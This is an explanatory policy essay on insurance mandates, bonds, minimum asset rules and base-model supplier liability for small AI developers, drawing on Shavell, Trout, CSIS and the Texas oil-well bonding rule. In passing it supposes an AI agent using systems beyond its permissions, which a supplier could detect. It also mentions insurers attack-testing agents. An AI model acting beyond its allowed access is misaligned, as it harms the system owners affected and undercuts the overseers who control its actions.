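Most business insurance policies written before the AI boom don't mention AI and therefore may cover it by default. Insurers have begun to rule out such coverage. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report in The Information that, by April, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers applied for such exclusions in 2026. Approval allows an insurer to add the exclusion when a policy comes up for renewal, but doesn't require it to.

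Some AI exclusions are broad. Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026 and defined the term to include models that produce code. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, wrote an exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies that removes cover for claims based on any use, development or deployment of AI. Even without an exclusion, the invented firm would get little help from a general liability policy, because the standard form does not count electronic data as property that can be damaged. The firm would have to rely on cyber insurance or on errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers claims that arise when a professional service or technology product fails.

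Specialist insurers are moving in the opposite direction. CSIS reports that CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026, and that Beazley asks applicants structured questions about how they govern their use of AI. Munich Re evaluated a mortgage-screening tool and insures its performance. Armilla, which sells cover through the Lloyd's of London market, assesses a model before insuring it. A policy it launched in 2025 pays if the model later performs worse than it did in that assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) links its cover to its own standard, AIUC-1, under which outsiders test how an AI agent behaves when someone attacks or misuses it. These checks range from a questionnaire to a technical examination, and only the examination comes close to the visible care in Shavell's model.

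These specialists cover at most $25m to $50m per customer, according to CSIS. With $50m of cover and $5m of its own, the invented firm would have $55m at stake, slightly less than the $60m it needs for care to be worthwhile under strict liability. The same policy would be enough under the negligence rule, where the firm needs $30m at stake.

According to Trout, a typical cyber policy costs between 0.05% and 0.5% of its limit (the most the insurer will pay), and errors-and-omissions cover for technology companies costs between 0.3% and 3%. Insurers told him they might cover an AI catastrophe for up to a few hundred million dollars at 6% to 10% of the limit, and he expects few would offer much more than $500m at any price. A fair price for the invented firm is 0.5% if it takes care and 1% if it does not. At 6%, it would pay $11.7m a year for $195m of cover, almost six times what it earns, so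 a $200m mandate would close the firm however careful it was.

A $50m policy priced at 3% of the limit would cost $1.5m. The firm could pay for both the policy and the cost of care and keep about $0.2m of its gain. Even a high premium will make the firm careful only if the insurer offers a careful firm a discount of at least $275,000, or 0.55% of the limit.

Opinions differ on whether the shortage of cover will last. CSIS, a think tank, concludes that generative AI fails three of nine criteria for insurability outright, because insurers do not know the largest possible loss or how often losses will occur, and cannot see what their customers are doing. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that such worries will prove exaggerated. They note that cyber insurance also began with small amounts of explicit cover and is now a $16.6bn business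 in the United States. CSIS estimates that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature.

Insurers may keep coverage limits low for longer because many developers depend on the same base models. Suppose an insurer covers 100 careless firms like the invented one for $200m each. If their accidents are independent, the insurer can expect one a year, and the chance of five or more in a year is below 0.4%. If all 100 firms have fine-tuned the same open-weight model and a fault in it can cause all the accidents at once, the insurer could owe $20bn in a day, which Trout estimates is about the most that commercial insurers will cover for any single company.

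### Will insurers look closely enough?

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, argue from the record of cyber insurance that insurers will price AI risk crudely. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security convened experts to promote cyber insurance, hoping that premium discounts would encourage good security as fire insurance had encouraged sprinklers. The market grew, but most insurers came to set premiums by a customer's revenue and industry. They relied on questionnaires, which can show that a company uses a second login check but not that it forgot to turn the check on for some old accounts. Detailed inspections were expensive, and insurers competing for customers in a growing market had reason to skip them.

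Schwarcz and Wolff add that attackers kept changing their methods, so old claims were a poor guide to new ones, and a surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers. Insurers also had a reason not to keep detailed records of incidents, because victims' lawyers might obtain them. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problems with AI. Premiums would be high enough to keep insurers solvent, but would lead developers to conclude that spending on safety does not pay. The two scholars want governments to require tests, audits and reports of harm instead.

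In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) replied that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously, and they have agreed on some precautions that every customer must take. He expects AI to be easier to test than many new technologies because an insurer can cheaply attack a live model to see how it responds. His employer, AIUC, would gain business from a mandate, though he says he completed the research before he joined and that the company did not fund it.

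His most important point is that even a crudely priced premium restrains activity. If the premium rises with the scale of a business, it makes expansion more expensive, even if it ignores how careful the business is. For the invented firm, a flat premium of $1.95m would rightly force a careless firm that gained only $1m a year to close. It would also close a firm that gained $1.5m and would have been worth running if it took care.

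Trout's argument depends on insurers choosing a measure of scale that reflects the danger. Revenue is a reasonable guide for a large laboratory, whose sales grow with the use of its models, but a poor one for a small developer whose agent can alter thousands of other people's computers. If an insurer charged the hypothetical firm the lowest usual rate for a technology company of its size, $195m of cover would cost $585,000 a year, less than a third of the claims the insurer should expect if the firm is careless. An insurer would do better to count the systems the agent can reach and the actions it can take without approval, both of which are easy to check.

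Schwarcz and Wolff are more convincing than Trout about small policies, and his research supports them. He reports that insurers work much harder to reduce the losses of a few large customers than those of many small ones, and that policies above about $100m get most of the attention. A $100,000 technical inspection is trivial beside a $2bn limit, but it would add 40% to the $250,000 that a $50m policy should cost a careful firm. Inspections would cost less per firm if many developers used the same base model, because an insurer could test that model once and then examine only what each developer had added.

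### When should the law compel firms to insure?

Economists usually give two reasons for compulsory insurance: some people don't buy cover they would want if they understood the risk, and others understand the risk but know they will never have to pay in full. Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, apply this reasoning to AI and argue against a single mandate for every system. The European Parliament had called in 2020 for compulsory insurance for all high-risk AI. The economic argument for compulsion is strongest where the likely damage exceeds what operators own, as with small developers.

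In an earlier paper, *Economic Criteria for Compulsory Insurance* (2006), Faure described three dangers of requiring insurance. If insurers cannot control moral hazard, the mandate spreads the problem to every firm it covers. If only one or two insurers offer the product, they can overcharge customers who have to buy it. And if firms may not operate without a policy, insurers in effect decide which firms may do business. Because so few specialists cover AI in 2026, a legislature has to take the last two dangers seriously.

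### Designing a mandate for small developers

Trout's preferred mandate would apply only to the few companies that train the most powerful models, and would cover only catastrophes. Each company would need roughly $2bn of cover or more, from an insurer with a strong credit rating. He expects little from a mandate that requires about $100m of cover from many developers and users of AI, allows exclusions and lets companies choose any insurer. A mandate for small developers would have to cover many firms with fairly small policies, but a legislature could still prohibit exclusions and require insurers to have strong credit ratings.

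A single required limit for every developer would be too high for a firm whose product summarises meeting notes and too low for one whose agent controls other people's computers. Trout suggests that cover could rise with activity if a mandate included smaller developers. Basing the limit on the most harm a product could do would also let a developer reduce its premium by restricting the product's permissions. The limit would have to start near the $25m to $50m that insurers now offer and rise as they became willing to offer more.

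A policy's exclusions matter as much as its limit. Trout says that existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. If the invented firm's agent shut down a water company's computers, a $200m policy with the usual exclusions might pay nothing. A mandate should therefore list the harms a policy must cover. It also needs to address claims made after a policy ends. Many liability policies cover only claims made while they are in force, so a developer that closes after an accident could leave later claimants without cover. The law can prevent this by requiring policies to accept claims for some years afterwards.

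Insurers often reserve the right to refuse payment if the customer breaks the policy's conditions. That threat deters a rich company but not a judgment-proof one, which would lose everything after a large accident anyway, and when the insurer refuses to pay, the victims bear the loss. British law on car insurance solves this by making the insurer pay the victim first, even if the driver gave it grounds to cancel the policy, and then letting it try to recover the money from the driver. A similar rule for AI would give insurers a strong reason to check a developer's precautions before an accident, since they could no longer avoid paying victims by finding a breach afterwards.

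Someone also has to check that firms are insured. Nearly every American state requires car insurance, but about one driver in seven had none in 2022, according to the Insurance Research Council. The invented firm would save $1.25m a year by ignoring a $200m mandate, so even if the penalty were the whole $5m it owns, inspectors would have to catch at least a quarter of uninsured firms to deter it. A lower detection rate would be enough to enforce the $300,000 precaution directly, because the firm saves only $275,000 by disobeying. But a certificate of insurance is much easier to check than the quality of a firm's monitoring. Insurers could report cancelled policies to a public register, and business customers and payment companies could refuse to deal with firms that were not on it. A developer that runs an open-weight model abroad and sells to nobody would escape these checks.

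A mandate should not let a small developer insure itself through a captive, an insurer that it owns, because the captive would hold only money that the developer already had. Requiring the insurer to have a strong credit rating would rule out most such arrangements without a special ban. Trout would ban captives for large laboratories, even though Google and Microsoft have plenty of money to back theirs, because a subsidiary is not independent and would not correct its parent's overconfidence.

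### If no insurer will offer cover

If no insurer will offer the required cover, an insurance mandate in effect bans the product. That may be the right result for some products, since insurers may refuse because the risk is too great. But they may also refuse simply because the risk is new, or because the market is too small to repay the cost of studying it.

For the large laboratories, Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it covers. Mutuals have a good record of preventing accidents, because members who pay for each other's mistakes have reason to watch each other and share what they know. American nuclear operators own one that covers some of their risks. Small software developers are less suited to a mutual because they are numerous, change often, compete with each other and would bring little capital. If 100 careful firms each had a 0.5% chance a year of causing a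 $200m accident, and each paid a fair premium of $1m, the mutual would collect $100m in its first year and a single accident would bankrupt it. The chance of at least one accident that year is 39%, so the mutual would need large reserves or an outside insurer behind it.

As a fallback, Trout suggests that governments force insurers to share the risk through a joint underwriting association, a pool financed by several insurers. This could work better for small developers than a mutual, since the insurers provide the capital and one team of engineers could inspect every developer. Premiums would probably be high, and an association without competitors would have less reason to keep them down. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for the extreme risks of the leading laboratories. Investors in these bonds earn interest but lose their money if a defined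 disaster happens. Arranging a bond costs too much for a firm with $5m, but a pool could issue them for its members.

Governments can also cover the largest losses. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a scheme in which private insurers pay losses up to a set amount and the federal government pays catastrophic losses above it, as the United States has done for nuclear accidents. It also recommends a national database of AI incidents and licensed organisations to verify developers' precautions, both of which would help insurers judge how careful a developer is. If the government charges every developer the same for this cover, or nothing, it removes the reward for care that the mandate was meant to create, a danger the fuel tank study illustrates.

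*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) proposes a public insurer that charges developers according to risk. Any developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. To estimate the risk, the government would survey experts, including the developers themselves, and pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum. This method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents collectively predicted. Under certain assumptions, respondents can expect to earn the most by answering honestly. The fees would help fund safety research.

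A firm that spends $2,000 on fine-tuning would fall far below any such threshold. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because experts can assess a handful of famous models but not thousands of obscure products. But they could estimate the risk of a class of products, such as agents that change software on other people's machines, and the government could set a basic charge for each class. That would restrain activity in the most dangerous classes. To reward care as well, the insurer would have to give a discount for a few precautions that an inspector can verify, as Michigan's insurers did when they charged less for a sound tank.

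## Requiring bonds or minimum assets

A developer that cannot find an insurer could put its own money at risk instead. The law can require this in several ways, which differ in who holds the money and who bears the loss.

Under a minimum asset requirement, a firm may operate only if it owns at least a stated amount of assets. The firm keeps them unless a court or regulator takes them. Victims bear any harm beyond the value of those assets. They may bear more than the law intended, because the owners can withdraw money or pledge assets to a lender after the regulator has checked the accounts. The rule therefore has to count assets net of debt and apply for as long as the firm operates.

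With a cash deposit, the state or an independent custodian holds the money, so neither owners nor lenders can take it. The owners still bear the loss, up to the size of the deposit, but they cannot use the money while it is held.

With a surety bond, a third party (the surety, usually an insurance company) promises to pay if the firm fails to meet an obligation, and can then recover the money from the firm. The surety therefore bears the loss only if the firm cannot repay it. A letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay on demand, works in much the same way.

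### Asset requirements as a filter

In Shavell's 2005 model, an asset requirement helps by keeping out the firms with the fewest assets, though it does not make any firm more careful. The excluded firms would take the least care and have the weakest reason to stay out of a business that does more harm than good. But the requirement also excludes some firms whose benefits would have outweighed the harm they caused, even with their lower level of care.

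Shavell proved that some minimum asset requirement is worthwhile if the average gain from the activity is less than the expected harm when nobody takes care. For businesses with the same risks as the invented firm, that harm is $2m a year. If such businesses gained $1.5m a year on average, the law should exclude at least the poorest of them. If they gained $3m, the law should set no minimum, because even careless firms would do more good than harm on average. The result assumes that rich and poor firms gain equally.

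He also proved that the best minimum asset requirement is always less than the full harm a firm could cause. A firm with $199m that might cause $200m of harm already behaves almost as well as one that could pay in full, so excluding it prevents hardly any bad decisions and loses whatever good the business does. In the hypothetical firm's line of work, a developer with $60m takes care voluntarily, so a $200m minimum would shut out many careful firms.

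Shavell's main model treats a firm's assets as fixed. He also discusses Pitchford's 1995 work, which assumed instead that owners could invest more to meet a minimum asset requirement. They would then have more to lose and would take more care. Shavell accepts that this possibility justifies a higher minimum, but still one below the level of harm, because raising capital is costly.

### An example in which assets beat insurance

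Shavell found that if insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement always does better than the best asset requirement, because it makes poor firms careful instead of excluding them. If insurers cannot observe care, either can be better. He proved this with an example in which half of the potential participants in an activity have $20 in assets and half have $50. In each group, half would gain $5 from taking part and half $13. Care costs $2.49 and reduces the probability of an accident, which does $100 of harm, from 15% to 10%.

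A careful participant costs society $12.49, made up of $2.49 for care and $10 of expected harm. Ideally, everyone who gains $13 from taking part would do so carefully, and everyone who gains $5 would stay out.

Suppose the law admits only people with $50. Taking care costs them $2.49 and reduces their expected loss by 5% of $50, or $2.50, so it is just worthwhile. Taking part then costs them $7.49, including care, so those who would gain $13 go ahead and those who would gain $5 do not. The rule also excludes people with $20 who would gain $13. They would not have taken care, because it would save them only $1, and they would have caused $15 of expected harm, more than their gain.

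Suppose the law instead requires that a participant's assets and insurance cover together reach a certain sum. If the sum is low, people with $20 take part and are careless. A careless participant's expected cost is 15% of the required sum, so the sum must exceed $86.67 to keep out those who gain $13. But people with $50 would then have to buy cover too. A premium of about $4 would leave them with $46 to lose, so taking care would save them only about $2.30, and they would stop doing so. No level of the insurance requirement does as well as the simple asset test.

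The example's result is very sensitive to the cost of care. If care cost $2, the people with $50 would remain careful under either rule. Shavell's other example, in which care makes no difference to the risk, favours insurance. An asset test there has to exclude everyone with less than $50 to deter people who gain too little from the activity, whereas an insurance rule admits anyone who can afford a $10 premium. Trout also notes that, in theory, asset requirements may work better when firms mainly control the probability of an accident, and insurance may work better when they mainly control its size.

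The case for an asset test is weak for small AI developers. The test works in Shavell's example because half the population is rich enough to be careful without insurance, but few small developers have anything like $60m.

### What it costs to lock up $60m

Under strict liability, the invented firm would find care worthwhile only if it had at least $60m of its own at stake. Suppose investors could earn 8% a year more elsewhere than the locked-up money earns. The firm would then pay $4.8m a year to keep a business that gains $2m, so it would close, even though society would be $0.7m a year better off if it operated carefully. Under the negligence rule, it would need only $30m, but this would cost $2.4m a year, so it would still close.

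An asset requirement is cheaper than a deposit if the firm can invest the money. At a net cost of 2% a year, holding $60m would cost $1.2m. After paying for care and allowing $0.3m for expected damages, the firm would keep $0.2m and stay open. But if the $1.2m reflects better uses that other businesses had for the capital, society loses more than the $0.7m it gains from the firm's careful operation.

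Insurance can achieve the same care with much less capital because one pool covers many firms. If 100 careful firms each deposited $55m to add to their own $5m, they would lock up $5.5bn. An insurer with $220m could pay $55m for each of four accidents in a year, and the chance of a fifth would be below one in 5,000. This calculation assumes accidents are independent, which is doubtful when many developers build on the same base model.

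### When a surety becomes an insurer

A firm with a surety bond pays a yearly fee, and how much capital it must also lock up depends on the collateral the surety demands. If the invented firm had to give the surety $60m in cash to obtain a $60m bond, it would bear the whole cost of a deposit and pay the fee as well. The surety would have nothing at risk, and so no reason to examine how the firm worked.

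Without collateral, the surety's right to recover its money is worth at most the $5m the firm owns. The surety must expect to lose the other $55m after an accident, so it is in effect an insurer and has to judge the risk like one. A fair fee would be $275,000 a year if the firm took care and $550,000 if it did not. An insurer would charge the same to bring the firm's total to $60m.

A bond has one advantage over insurance for firms with substantial assets. A firm with $80m that buys $200m of insurance from an insurer that cannot observe its care no longer has its own money at risk. If it posts a $200m bond instead, the surety can claim the firm's $80m as repayment after an accident. Care is still worth about $400,000 a year to the firm, so it pays for the $300,000 precaution. Sureties also commonly ask owners to guarantee repayment personally. This lets them reach a founder's savings, which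 courts allow only unpredictably.

Texas began requiring security from all oil and gas operators in 2002. The Texas House Committee on Environmental Regulation's *Interim Report 2002* describes a dispute over how much a bond should cost. The Railroad Commission, the state's oil regulator, considered a yearly fee of up to 12% of the bond's value reasonable, while trade groups wanted a limit of 3% or 4%. One commissioner complained that some sureties refused to issue a bond unless the operator put up the bond's full value in cash.

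These prices look high compared with the claims. Between 1995 and June 2002, the bonds in force averaged $32.7m a year, and only two operators forfeited theirs, for a total of $100,000, or about 0.04% a year. But that record was a poor guide to the firms that would now need bonds, because before 2002 most risky operators had cheaper ways to comply and the sureties could choose their customers. A surety would have even less evidence about an unfamiliar AI developer. At 3%, a $60m bond would cost the invented firm $1.8m a year, and with the cost of care added, the firm would close.

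### The Texas bonding rule

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it so that oil, gas and salty water cannot leak into groundwater or the air. An orphan well is one whose operator has disappeared or cannot pay, which leaves the job to the state. According to the Texas committee, wells were orphaned after operators sold declining ones to firms with ever lower costs, some of which had no money left for plugging. A few firms bought old wells just to strip out and sell the equipment before going out of business.

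Texas had required some operators to post bonds since 1991, but one with a clean record could pay a $100 fee instead. A law passed in June 2001 largely ended that option and required every operator to provide a bond, a letter of credit or a cash deposit to secure the plugging and clean-up of its wells. The amount was either $2 per foot of well depth or a single sum for all the operator's wells, which ranged from $25,000 to $250,000 depending on how many it had. Until September 2004, an operator could instead pay a non-refundable yearly fee of 12.5% of the bond. In principle, an operator with a clean record that could not find a reasonably priced bond could also pay $1,000 instead, but the commission granted hardly any of these exemptions.

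Boomhower studied the rule's effects in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019). The law required a bond or its equivalent in cash or credit, though the paper's abstract calls this an insurance requirement and the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) describes it as a duty to buy private insurance. That description is reasonable where a surety issued a bond without full collateral, but an operator that deposited cash had no insurer to judge its risk.

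Each Texas operator had to comply with the rule when it next renewed its yearly licence, between March 2002 and February 2003, in a month the state had assigned long before. This made a good experiment, because Boomhower could compare firms that already had to post security with similar firms that did not yet have to. He classed the smallest 80% of operators, those with annual revenue of up to about $1m, as small and compared them with the largest 20%.

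Small firms left the industry in large numbers. The table uses estimates from Boomhower's *Online Appendix*, with years running from March to February.

| Operators by size | Left in the year before the rule | Left in the year the rule took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |
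| All | 9.2% | 14.9% |

The overall rate dropped to 5.5% in the following year, so the rule may have hastened some departures that would have happened soon anyway.

Output fell much less than the number of firms. Small firms that had to post security cut production by about 5%, and most of the output they gave up moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Among the smallest 60% of operators, 15.6% of leases changed hands in the year of the rule, compared with 9.0% in the surrounding years. The lost production was expensive to extract, and the environmental damage from it may have exceeded its value.

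Firms leaving the industry together orphaned about 16 wells a month before the rule and about three a month afterwards. After adjusting for how many leases each firm ran, Boomhower estimates that orphaning fell by 65% overall and by 76% among small firms. Violations of water-protection rules fell by 25% overall and by 33% among small firms, while large firms showed no clear change. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases from a well, fell by 69%, or by 51% when he used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison.

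The results for orphan wells and departures are the most convincing, because both changed sharply when firms first had to post security, and mainly among the firms the rule should have affected. The evidence on violations and blowouts is weaker, because Boomhower measured both from June 2001, when the law passed, although no firm had to post security until the following March. Operators may have improved their practices early to impress sureties, but something else may also have changed that summer. He checked the state's other new rules and found them mostly procedural.

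The figures also do not measure how much of the gain came from firms becoming more careful and how much from the worst firms leaving, though both happened, according to the American Economic Association. This matters for AI because, unlike an oil well, an AI business may be able to move abroad, and a rule that works mainly by removing weak firms does not help if their founders can carry on there.

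The bonds also worked even though they were much smaller than the harm. A 5,000-foot well needed a $10,000 bond, while Boomhower roughly estimates that an orphan well does $119,900 of damage, nearly all of it from the risk to groundwater. Plugging the well and cleaning up the site cost about $14,300. The bonds probably worked because a bond, like a conduct-based fine, only has to outweigh what the firm saves by neglecting its duty. A firm that would forfeit $10,000 saves little by walking away from a $14,300 job.

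Texas law also prevented oil operators from evading the rule by borrowing, because the state's claim on an insolvent operator's assets ranks ahead of secured lenders' claims. People harmed by an AI developer have no such priority over its secured lenders.

### Why bond amounts drift low

Most American states require bonds for oil and gas wells, yet millions of abandoned wells remain unplugged. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* compared 13 states and found that in 11 of them the required bonds were less than the average cost of plugging an orphan well. Economist Sarah Armitage, interviewed on Resources Radio, gives the example of a bond of $5,000 to $10,000 for a well that costs $50,000 to plug, a gap that makes it cheaper for the operator to forfeit the bond than to plug the well.

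One cause is that legislators set bond amounts in dollars and don't raise them as costs rise. In testimony for a bill that would have let regulators update the Texas formula every year, the Sierra Club noted that $2 a foot meant a $2,000 bond for a 1,000-foot well, while plugging a well had recently cost $23,000 on average. Blanket bonds, which cover all of an operator's wells, widen the gap as the operator adds wells. On federal land, the minimum bond for all of an operator's wells in one state was $500,000 in September 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. That would cover only seven wells at the government's average cost of $71,000 each.

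Political pressure also lowers the amounts required, because operators know they will have to pay, while the people whose water might be contaminated with oil in 20 years don't know who they are. Within months of the Texas rule taking effect, 19 state legislators asked for a study of its economic impact, and a trade group sued over the 12% price limit. The state comptroller complained that the rule was ruining small operators and so leaving the state with more wells to plug. Boomhower's findings contradict her claim about the wells, but she made it while firms were closing, years before that evidence was available.

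Regulators in several states told ProPublica that they can demand larger bonds as wells stop producing. By then an operator has little revenue, and the demand may push it into the bankruptcy the bond was meant to cover. Armitage reports a widespread concern that regulators hold back for this reason. Industry representatives reply that companies already pay for plugging through fees on production. These fees raise money, but a careful operator pays the same rate as one that plans to abandon its wells.

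Owners can weaken a bond further by selling the asset to someone poorer. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states and found that low-earning wells were especially likely to pass to small firms. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) found that, among wells that had stopped producing, those that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later. Small firms may also be better at running old wells cheaply, so not every sale is an attempt to escape liability. But sellers have less to gain from choosing a buyer that will never pay if their own bond must stay in place until the buyer posts an adequate one.

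Some states have begun to respond. Peltz (2026) reports in *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* that Utah and New Mexico have raised their requirements. In May 2025, the Texas legislature passed a bill requiring operators to plug wells inactive for at least 15 years (Texas Tribune, 2025).

### What a bond could secure for AI

A plugging bond covers a job that is known from the start: the oil or gas well will need plugging, an engineer can estimate the cost, and an inspector can confirm that the work is done. The cost of the harm an AI product might do cannot be estimated in this way. The harm may appear years after the developer has closed, for example when an attacker finds a flaw that an agent left in someone's software. By then, several people and other AI tools may have changed the same code, and a court may be unable to determine which of them was responsible.

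A bond that paid only after victims had proved their losses would therefore share most of the weaknesses of liability. A bond large enough to make the invented firm careful would probably also put it out of business. Insurance is better suited to covering victims' losses, where insurers will offer it. Bonds are more promising for duties that, like plugging a well, a regulator can list in advance, price and check.

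One such duty is paying fines. The subsidiary in the earlier example has only $100,000, so no fine can deter it from skipping the $300,000 precaution. If it had to deposit $1m before it could operate, it would have $1.1m to lose, and a fine of that size would deter it as long as inspectors caught more than about 27% of breaches. A deposit also stops owners from emptying the company before a fine arrives. A surety bond would work less well unless the surety took collateral or a parent-company guarantee, because otherwise the surety would lose the $1m instead of the owners.

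A bond could also cover the work of closing a product down safely. If the hypothetical firm fails, someone should cancel its agent's access to customers' systems, tell customers what the agent changed, and preserve the logs that might later help to trace a fault. A contractor could quote a price for this work, as a plugging company does for a well. Suppose the quote was $300,000, and the regulator added $200,000 for the first days of containing an accident if the firm did not do so itself.

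| What the bond secures | Amount | When it pays | When the firm gets it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for breaking safety rules | $1m | A fine is final and the firm has not paid it | After the product closes and the time limit for fining past breaches has run out |
| Closing the product safely | $300,000 | The firm stops supporting the product without finishing the listed steps | When an inspector confirms that the steps are complete |
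| Containing an accident | $200,000 | The firm disobeys an order to contain it | Two years after the product closes |

At 8%, a $1.5m deposit would cost the firm $120,000 a year, which it could afford. None of the payments requires proof of who caused a loss or how large it was. If an accident has left victims unpaid, the law should let them claim the part of the deposit reserved for fines before the state does, since that money would otherwise have been available to them.

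These amounts would also become too low over time if a legislature wrote them into a statute. To prevent this, the regulator could get a new quotation for the closing work each year and raise the deposit for fines in line with the cost of the precautions it requires. It should ask for a larger sum when a developer gains customers or gives its agent wider permissions, while investors are still willing to provide the money. A product that only summarises meeting notes might need no bond.

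The bond would still let some businesses that do more harm than good continue, because its $120,000 yearly cost is far below the expected harm that remains after care. Holding the bond for a fixed period also cannot cover every delayed accident. Two years might be enough for an agent that runs on the developer's own computers and stops when the firm closes it. But if the firm has published its fine-tuned weights, other people can run them indefinitely, and no inspector can certify that the product is closed. No date for returning the money would be safe, so the regulator would have to decide beforehand whether to allow publication.

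## Holding the base model's supplier liable

A small developer can offer only as much insurance or security as it can afford, but the supplier of its base model may be worth billions of dollars. The law could make that supplier pay for some or all of the harm the developer causes. This is a form of vicarious liability, which extends responsibility for harm to someone connected with the person who did it. Shavell's examples include holding a parent liable for a child, a general contractor for a small company working on its project, and a lender for a borrower.

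Suppose the law makes the supplier pay whatever the hypothetical firm cannot. After a $200m accident, the firm loses its $5m and the supplier pays the other $195m. Without the precaution, the supplier's expected liability is $1.95m a year. The precaution halves the risk, which saves the supplier $975,000 a year and the firm $25,000. Even after the $300,000 annual cost of the precaution, the two companies are together $700,000 a year better off, so a supplier that can observe whether the firm takes it will insist on it.

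### Price, contract and monitoring

A supplier that sells access can add the expected cost to its price. The invented firm's agent does 20,000 jobs a year, so the charge would be $97.50 a job if the firm is careless and $48.75 if it is careful. Including the cost of care and the risk to its own $5m, the firm's yearly cost would be $2m if careless and $1.3m if careful. These equal the business's costs to society, so the firm would make the right decisions about how careful to be and whether to operate, as it would if fully insured by an insurer that could observe its care.

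As with insurance, $55m of supplier liability would be enough to make care worthwhile, but some businesses that do more harm than good would continue.

The supplier could also use its contract to require the developer to restrict the agent's permissions, let an auditor inspect its monitoring, or carry insurance. A promise by the developer to repay the supplier would be worth nothing after a $200m accident, because the victims would already have taken the developer's assets.

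A supplier may be better than an insurer at monitoring the firm. If it runs the model on its own computers, it handles every request and answer, including the commands the agent sends to other systems. It could notice the agent using systems it isn't permitted to use and suspend the firm's access that day. It would not see whether the person hired to watch the agent was paying attention. Checking would be worthwhile as long as it cost less than the $700,000 a year that the two companies gain from care.

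A liable supplier also has reason to improve the base model itself. If 100 careless firms like the hypothetical one use the same model, a $5m improvement that cut each firm's risk by a tenth would prevent $20m of expected harm a year. The improvement would save the supplier $19.5m but each developer only $5,000, so no developer would pay for it.

These benefits shrink if the supplier cannot tell careless customers from harmless ones. If ten of its 1,000 customers were careless firms like the invented one and the rest sold harmless products, spreading the expected liability equally would add $19,500 a year to every customer's bill. The harmless firms would subsidise the careless ones, and some harmless firms might stop using the model. A supplier could reduce this problem by charging more for agents that can change other people's systems, much as insurers charge more for riskier trades.

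### When the supplier cannot see care

Economists have studied this problem mainly for banks, because American pollution law once seemed to make lenders pay for their borrowers' waste. In *United States v. Fleet Factors* (1990), a federal appeals court suggested that a lender could be liable if it was involved deeply enough in a borrower's finances that it could influence how the borrower handled hazardous waste.

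Pitchford's *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (1995) identified two opposing effects of lender liability when the lender cannot observe how much care the firm takes. A liable lender wants less risk, so it may get the owners to put more of their own money into the firm, which gives them more to lose. But the lender also charges for the liability it still bears, which leaves the owners with less profit to protect. Che and Spier found the same drawback in paying victims before lenders.

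The second effect can make a careful firm careless. Suppose the invented firm could halve its risk for $100,000 a year instead of $300,000, and its owners fear losing both its $5m and its future profits, which they value at ten times its yearly earnings. The supplier cannot see whether the firm takes the precaution.

| Supplier's liability | Yearly charge to a careful firm | What the owners could lose | Value of care to the owners | Result |
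|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $24m | $120,000 | Care |
| $40m | $200,000 | $22m | $110,000 | Care |
| $195m | $975,000 | $14.25m | $71,250 | No care |

Under full liability, the supplier would foresee the firm's carelessness and charge $1.95m, which would take almost all of the firm's gain. Partial liability avoids this, since the firm would stay careful as long as the supplier's liability did not exceed $80m. At $80m, the supplier would charge $400,000. Partial liability is still better than no supplier liability, because the firm pays for more of the risk it creates and victims can collect $85m instead of $5m.

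Boyer and Laffont reached similar conclusions about banks in *Environmental Risks and Bank Liability* (1997). In *The Search for Deep Pockets* (1997), Boyd and Ingberman gave a different reason for partial liability. A company that expects to pay for others' accidents may reduce its capital to limit its exposure, and so run its own business less efficiently. A supplier could do this by releasing its models through a subsidiary. If the subsidiary had $10m, it and the invented firm could lose only $15m between them in an accident, too little to make the $300,000 precaution worthwhile.

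Pommey (2026), in *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers*, argues for putting the whole penalty on the richer party. An older result, the Equivalence Principle, holds that if a company must ensure that its contractor can pay any fine, it doesn't matter how the law divides the fine, because the two can adjust their contract to compensate. Pommey points out that the company has no reason to provide the money unless forced to, because the two of them together save whatever the contractor cannot pay. If the law split a $200m penalty equally between a rich supplier and the invented firm, which has only $5m, they would pay $105m in total. If it charged the supplier alone, they would pay the full $200m.

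In Pommey's model, the contractor takes less care as its share of the penalty rises, even though the company cannot observe that care. The regulator should therefore penalise only the company, unless the contractor has most of the bargaining power. In that case the contractor may take too much care, and the total penalty should be lower.

Pommey and Pitchford describe different businesses. In Pommey's model, a company hires the contractor and keeps the project's profits, and the regulator cares only about preventing accidents. This fits a large company that commissions a small one to fine-tune an AI model for it. The invented firm owns its product and keeps its profits, so a charge from its supplier leaves it with less to lose, as in Pitchford's model. In *The Benefits of Extended Liability* (2003), Hiriart and Martimort also analysed how the relationship between a risky firm and the buyers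 of its goods affects vicarious liability.

For small developers that work for themselves, limited supplier liability therefore seems safer when the supplier cannot observe how much care they take. The best limit depends on figures that no legislature has, including how much a developer's owners value its future. Full liability is easier to defend when the supplier can observe the developer's care.

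### Selling access or releasing the weights

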